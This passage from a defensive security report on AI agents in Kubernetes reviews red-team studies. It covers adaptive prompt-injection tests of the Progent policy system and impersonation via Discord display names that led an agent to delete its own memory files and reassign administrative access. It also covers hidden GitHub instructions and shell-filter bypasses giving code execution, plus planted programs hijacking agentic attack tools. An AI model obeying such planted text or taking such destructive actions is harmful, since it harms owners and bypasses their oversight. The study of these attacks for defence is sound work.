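The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample. A real attacker doesn't pick attacks at random and will keep using one that works. Repeated trials are of little use for a fixed rule such as the replica minimum, because the same request should always get the same answer. A better test varies the request, for example by sending the replica count as text or changing it through the autoscaler.

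### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests of a control outside the model. They tested Progent, the tool-call policy system described earlier, on three parts of the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulate a bank, Slack and an office workspace. In each part, they combined the first eight user tasks with every attack goal, and they ran the whole set three times.

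Progent's default configuration lets a language model widen the policy in response to tool results. The adaptive attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine, already approved step.

| Part of AgentDojo | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
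|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall. The researchers suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow it. If so, the result reflects a weak attack rather than Progent's strength. Counting the harmful calls that the agent attempted would help test this explanation.

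The workspace results don't measure Progent's effect, because the agent ignored the planted text even without a defence. The workspace tasks mostly involved reading and summarising, while the banking and Slack tasks already required the agent to act. Excluding workspace raises the mean attack success rates to 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. The checkout agent does both kinds of work, so testing only its investigations could make it look safer than it is during repairs.

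In this set-up, Progent cut task completion by more than a third and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the policies, so a stronger one might do better. The results varied little across three runs, but every run used the same tasks and attacks with the model's randomness turned down, so this consistency is not evidence that the results hold for other attacks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of control, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

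No model can widen the checkout policy, so an attacker would have to try something else, such as persuading the engineer who approves restarts or doing harm through permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues say the next step is to test attacks that stay within permitted actions.

### Which actions reach a control

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measured how much of an agent's activity different controls evaluate. It identified 15 routes by which an agent program can act, including calls to tool servers, direct network connections and scheduled jobs. It compared eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to a control in the operating system's kernel.

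The first stage of guardscope inspects a control's source code and predicts which routes the control can check. The second runs 15 actions through a real agent program without a model, so the actions are the same in every run. A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel, and guardscope compares this record with the control's own log.

An action counts as checked if the access control made a decision about it, prevented if it was stopped by something else, such as a network block, and bypassed if it took effect without a check. Before each run, the control must refuse a forbidden action and log the refusal. This confirms that the control is working, because one that was still starting up would seem to have missed every action.

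The table shows three of the arrangements. The counts in its first row follow from the results for each type of action.

| Arrangement | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway for all tool calls, with other network access blocked | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent program's own permission checks, plus a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The first two arrangements checked all seven tool calls but no file writes, new processes or attempts to read credentials. ActPlane missed every tool call but checked seven of the other eight actions. Combining ActPlane with a gateway for all tool calls would therefore have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination. The remaining action was a single network packet, which ActPlane missed because of a documented gap. The checkout agent's egress policy should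 block such a packet.

A gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, whereas a kernel control can detect that a process opened a file but not which tool call caused it. Kernel controls can also be awkward to deploy. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested.

These numbers measure only coverage, and a badly written policy may still make the wrong decision about a checked action. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis, not testing. The tests ran on Docker Compose, a tool for running containers on one machine, so they didn't cover RBAC, admission policies or Kubernetes network rules. A team could adapt the method by running a fixed set of actions from the agent's pod and comparing the gateway's log with the API server's audit log and a kernel sensor's output.

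### A proposed benchmark for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha proposes a benchmark, modelled on AgentDojo, that would test agents in a real cluster. Each test would pair a legitimate task with an attack planted in a log, an event, an annotation, a configuration object, a ticket or a tool description. The same pairs would run with no controls, with defences in the prompt only, with each of the design's seven technical layers alone, and with everything together. The benchmark would measure attack success rate and task completion for each of these ten configurations. Separate experiments would measure the delay each control adds, how many approvals an incident needs, and how long those approvals take.

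The paper reports no results from this benchmark, and nobody else appears to have published any. The closest test may be in *TriFleetRCA* (2026), which describes a system that diagnoses Kubernetes faults with a model in the company's own cluster. The test changed one of the runbooks that the model reads to include an instruction to delete a namespace. Qwen2.5-14B followed the instruction in none of 20 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%, or higher if the runs were not independent. The instruction was also obvious, and *TriFleetRCA* acknowledges that a more natural wording would get past the system's filter.

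Podala Narasimha's benchmark would have trouble distinguishing its ten configurations when used with the most resistant models. If a model follows only 0.2% of planted instructions, attack success rates will be close to zero in every configuration, and thousands of trials may not show which layers work. Using a vulnerable model or sending the harmful calls directly would show the differences more clearly.

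## What have security tests of deployed agents found?

Researchers have attacked several agent systems that, like the checkout agent, hold credentials and act on text from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on authorised break-in attempts against two proprietary products. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* audits twelve tools that use agents to attack other systems. Ten of the tools also went through a large automated test.

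*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) is based on public reports about OpenClaw rather than on attacks run for the study. The healthcare agents that Maiti describes and the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* all use this framework.

| Study | Automated? | On Kubernetes? | What carries over to the checkout agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | No, people devised and carried out the attacks | No, each agent had its own virtual machine | How agents treat requests from people without authority |
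| Eykholt and colleagues | No, a security team attacked the products | One of the two products ran its tools there | The effects of weak isolation and weak command filters |
| *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* | Partly, software ran the opening attack 180 times | No, most of the tools used Docker containers | The need to keep keys away from the component that runs commands |
| Akhond and colleagues | No, they classified reports | No | The kinds of flaw, but not how common they are |

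### Who can give an agent orders

Each agent in *Agents of Chaos* had an owner named in its standing instructions, but other people could also reach it by email or Discord. The agents had unrestricted shell access, and according to Bau Lab (2026), which hosts the study's website, nobody had to approve their individual actions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

In the clearest identity failure, an agent called Ash accepted a Discord display name as proof of identity. A researcher asked Ash for private information about other people, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. This didn't work in the same channel, because Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was still the same. But it worked in a new private channel, where Ash's context didn't include the earlier exchange. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted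 the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found this route, so a team can't conclude much from a handful of failed attempts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions. This would help, but the model would still have to check the sender's ID against it. In the checkout design, the gateway takes the user's name from a verified login, so Jo can't impersonate Priya by renaming herself in a chat.

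In most of the other failures, the agents carried out requests from people they had no reason to obey, without being given a false name. They did this as long as the requests didn't look harmful. The agent Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email.

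In these cases, verifying the sender would only have confirmed that the request came from a stranger. The agents also needed a rule about what a stranger may do. In the terms used earlier, a stranger's permissions *U* should be almost empty, so their intersection with the agent's permissions would be too.

The table covers all eleven cases, the same ones as in Maiti's untested mapping of controls. The right-hand column is inferred from the case descriptions, because nobody has rerun the cases with an identity check in place.

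| Case | What happened | Would verifying the sender have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of the owner | Ash deleted its own files for an impostor | Yes |
| False emergency | An impostor had Ash send a defamatory message to all its contacts | Yes |
| Obedience to non-owners | Agents ran commands and handed over email records | Only with a rule on what strangers may do |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | An agent sent out bank and medical details | Only with such a rule |
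| Disproportionate response | Ash wiped its email set-up to protect a stranger's secret | Only with such a rule |
| Pressure through guilt | A researcher got Ash to delete memories and agree to leave the server | In part, since a rule could protect the files but not stop Ash from making promises |
| Editable rulebook | Ash followed rules that a stranger could change at any time | Not reliably |
| Endless loops | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days | In part, since an owner's request could also start a loop |
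| Exhausted storage | About ten large emails overloaded the mail server | No, this needs limits on size and storage |
| Provider's restrictions | The model provider's service cut off answers on political topics | No |
| Collaboration | One agent taught another how to download research papers | Not applicable, as this was mostly a success |

The study also describes five attacks that failed. Ash, for example, rejected more than 14 variations of a prompt injection that used fake system commands and authority tags. But the agents were inconsistent. When a researcher asked two agents with the same model and owner to move a file, one refused and the other complied. A permission check outside the model would have treated both requests the same way.

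Shapira and colleagues are pessimistic about authentication because models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. This is a good argument against relying on the model to authenticate senders, but it doesn't apply to a gateway that verifies the sender of a message before the model receives it. The gateway still can't verify the origin of all the text the agent later reads.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to measure how often they do. Its agents also had far more freedom than the checkout agent should have. An agent that can only read logs and request a restart can't wipe a mail server, even if someone asks it to.

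### Instructions that others can edit or hide

The editable rulebook shows how an attack can outlast the conversation in which it began. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher kept control of the document and later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to persuade another agent to shut down. It also passed the link to a second agent without being asked.

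Checking who sent a message offers limited protection here, because the agent can later read the rules from its own memory while it works for its owner. The checkout agent would face the same risk if it followed a runbook on a wiki that many employees can edit. The team could instead keep runbooks in Git, require a review for each change, and give the agent a fixed version, similar to pinning a tool's description by its hash.

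Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers could also hide instructions from the person who was supposed to approve them. One assistant they attacked reads bug reports on GitHub, finds the faulty code and proposes a fix. A repository's owner starts it by adding a tag to a report. The assistant processed the report's raw text, which can include text that GitHub doesn't display, so an owner could approve a harmless-looking report and unknowingly pass on an attacker's instructions.

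The assistant's developers had said that an owner who adds the tag is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That consent means little if the owner can't see the instructions, so the log lines in checkout's approval requests should appear exactly as the agent received them, including characters that a browser would normally hide.

The assistant was also vulnerable to false evidence. When an error message in a report didn't match the code, the assistant often trusted the report, and its proposed fix could then introduce a new flaw. Pasquini and colleagues planted similar false diagnoses in logs.

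The GitHub assistant posted detailed replies even when an attack failed, and anyone could practise on their own repository before attacking a more valuable one. Attackers would probably lack this advantage against checkout, because someone who plants a line in checkout's logs doesn't normally see the agent's response. The team should keep those responses private, for example by not letting the agent post its findings on a public status page.

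### Filters that miss what the program does

The GitHub assistant could run only the shell commands on an approved list, which its developers based on the commands that agents used in benchmarks. They left out commands they considered dangerous and banned certain options of the others. However, some approved commands can start other programs, and the filter skipped its check for forbidden commands once it had found an approved one. As a result, anyone who could open a bug report could run any code on the assistant's host.

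The attack tools in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* had a similar weakness. Seven of the 12 had guardrails, such as a list of government websites that the agent must not attack, and the researchers could get around the guardrails in all seven. The guardrails checked the commands that the model proposed, but not the resulting network traffic. An attacker who gained control of the machine that ran the commands could therefore run their own without being checked.

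Both findings support giving the checkout agent a few narrow tools instead of a shell, and adding an egress policy that covers traffic that bypasses the gateway.

Detailed filters can also cause problems. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found permission lists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which list takes priority. A user can easily write a policy that permits more than intended, and an automated audit may not flag this because the policy is technically valid.

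OpenClaw also claimed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, for six parts of its system. These claims could not be checked because the repository with the proofs was no longer available.

### Inside a Kubernetes container

The other product in the penetration tests was a platform where users build and publish their own chatbots. Users could give a chatbot a Python interpreter or write new tools for it, so the platform ran arbitrary code by design. The tests examined whether that code could reach anything outside the chatbot.

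The code ran in a Kubernetes container, so of the four studies, this one provides the most direct evidence about Kubernetes. Eykholt and colleagues found several weaknesses, each corresponding to a control described earlier.

| Weakness in the container | Relevant control |
|---|---|
| It could contact any outside address | An egress policy |
| It had few limits on system calls and could access sensitive resources on the host | A restricted pod, with gVisor or Kata Containers |
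| It contained certificates, system details and the addresses of internal services | A minimal image, with only the settings the code needs |
| Files from earlier sessions remained, so one user could read another's data | A new sandbox for each session |

None of these findings depended on a flaw in Kubernetes. The chatbot platform's developers treated it as a place for experiments and expected users to add safeguards before putting a chatbot into production.

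The model provided little protection either. When the testers asked for code that would give an outsider control of the container, the model identified that the code might be unsafe but still wrote and ran it. A debugging page also let users run their tools without involving the model.

The GitHub assistant's container was no better isolated. The testers could use it to reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring didn't raise an alarm because it looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, and these requests came from a trusted internal service. Alerts for checkout should therefore also cover unusual behaviour by the agent's own account, such as an attempt to list Secrets.

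Eykholt and colleagues don't report the number of flaws or any success rates. Their study is good evidence that products from companies with formal security reviews can have basic weaknesses, but it covered only two products, tested in 2025, so it doesn't show how common those weaknesses are now.

### Testing agents as targets

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* set up three fake targets to measure how easily a hostile target could take over the agent testing it. Each contained a program that seemed useful for completing the test but gave the attacker control once the agent ran it. The files contained no instructions to the agent, so there was no prompt injection to detect.

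The researchers copied the prompts and main tools of ten testing agents into a common program and ran each with six models against each of the three targets, for a total of 180 runs. The attacker gained control in 176 of them (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused to start the security test. Every agent that began the test eventually inspected the planted program, judged it acceptable and ran it.

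The attack succeeded in all 30 runs against Claude Opus 4.8. Models of its generation usually recognise explicit injections, according to the researchers, so a low attack success rate on an injection benchmark doesn't show that a model can resist this kind of deception. The 97.8% still needs some caution, because it comes from only three planted programs and because a security tester's job involves downloading and running unfamiliar files. The checkout agent has no reason to do that, and limiting its tools can prevent it.

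The tool's design determines what the attacker gains next. These tools generally have an orchestrator, which runs the model's loop and needs the API keys, and a worker, which executes commands. The planted program gives the attacker control of the worker. The researchers then looked for ways to get further in all 12 tools, using each tool's default settings but turning on any optional protection.

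| What an attacker on the worker could gain | Tools affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Use of the worker against any target, despite guardrails | 12 |
| Secrets, such as the key for the model provider | 11 |
| Control that survives a restart, through changes to the tool's code or settings | 10 |
| Access to the operator's own machine or its network | 10 |

In most of the affected tools, the attacker could run any program on the operator's machine. The number of such tools is eight in the paper's text, but its summary table appears to show nine. In one tool, STRIX, none of the attacks the researchers tried reached the secrets or the host.

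The main cause was weak separation between the worker and the orchestrator. Some tools ran both in the same container, and three had no sandbox. Others used separate containers but let the worker edit files that the orchestrator later ran, or send the orchestrator unauthenticated commands over a shared network.

The tool RedAmon shows that separate containers are not enough to limit a component's access. Its orchestrator and worker each had their own container but used the same internal key, so other services could not give the worker less access than the orchestrator. Those services also didn't check which user's data a request concerned. An attacker who compromised the worker could therefore read every user's records, including any passwords typed into a chat.

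The researchers recommend designing these tools as if the worker were hostile. The worker should have as few privileges as possible and no secrets, and the orchestrator should act as its credential proxy.

By the same reasoning, a testing agent in a cluster needs its own narrow identity, not the credentials of the engineer who starts it. DarkMoon, one of the audited tools, gives its container the directory where kubectl normally stores a user's cluster credentials. If that user administers production, a hostile target could gain administrative access to it through the tool.

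The testing agent shouldn't share the checkout agent's ServiceAccount either. With a separate account in the test cluster, the audit log shows which agent made each request, and the testing agent needs permission only for the planned attacks, such as impersonating the `checkout-tools` account to test the admission policy. The orchestrator's pod can hold the account's token, so that the worker's pod has none.

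Many security tools also need extra container privileges because they build raw network packets. A worker with those privileges violates the restricted Pod Security Standard, so a team using such a tool has to relax the standard for the worker's namespace. This is another reason to run these tests in a separate cluster, away from production services.

### Flaws and fixes that practitioners describe

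User reports can cover problems that penetration testers did not look for. Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues with a security label. Two language models filtered the Reddit posts, and people then reviewed the results. This left 162 posts and 180 issues that described a specific security concern. The researchers classified these reports using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a report could be assigned more than one weakness.

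| Type of weakness | Share of 521 labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | Exposed control pages and permissions that are too broad |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Private messages, files or keys that appear in outputs or dashboards |
| Injection | 16.7% | Untrusted text that influences the model or its tools |
| Execution | 11.7% | Add-ons from strangers that run with the agent's permissions |
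| Secrets | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 4.2% | Services that outsiders can reach |
| Resources | 3.5% | Loops that use up money or computing time |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

One user reported that an agent had sent messages from their accounts without permission. Another reported that an agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. A budget or circuit breaker should end this kind of loop.

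The researchers also extracted 543 suggested fixes from the Reddit comments. The most common was limiting the agent's permissions (27%), followed by isolation (17%), monitoring (14%) and more careful vetting of add-ons (12%). Credential management, human approval and network restrictions each made up about 10%. None of these seven groups depends on making the model better at recognising attacks, although injection accounts for a sixth of the labels.

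One commenter recommended giving the agent a GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else must accept. The checkout agent's design has the same limit, since the agent proposes lasting changes through Git but can't merge them. OpenClaw's developers have made similar repairs by tightening the separation between chat channels, extending the logs and adding a page where users approve pending actions.

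These numbers measure what people wrote about, not how often the flaws occur. Nobody confirmed that each reported weakness was exploitable, and a popular fix may not be effective. The study may also have missed many relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found no errors, but by the formula in the previous section, the true error rate could be as high as 1.8%. Since the models rejected most of the 25,000 posts, that rate would mean several hundred missed posts, more than the 162 the study found. Companies that run agents in production may also report their problems privately, if at all.

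Eykholt and colleagues recommend similar controls: sandboxing, fine-grained access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and logging. They consider role-based access control (RBAC) insufficient for agents because untrusted text can influence each action, and they want access decisions to also depend on the user, the task and the sensitivity of the data. RBAC is still useful for setting an outer limit on what the checkout agent can do. Their advice to scan inputs for injection patterns looks less promising because such filters performed poorly in *LogJack*.

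Both groups of researchers also argue that developers should build in these protections instead of leaving them to users. OpenClaw, for example, runs its main session without a sandbox unless the user changes the settings. Kubernetes has permissive defaults too, including open network access and an automatic ServiceAccount token. A platform team can change these defaults for agents by providing a namespace with a default egress policy and a fixed pod template, so engineers don't have to remember each setting when they deploy an agent.
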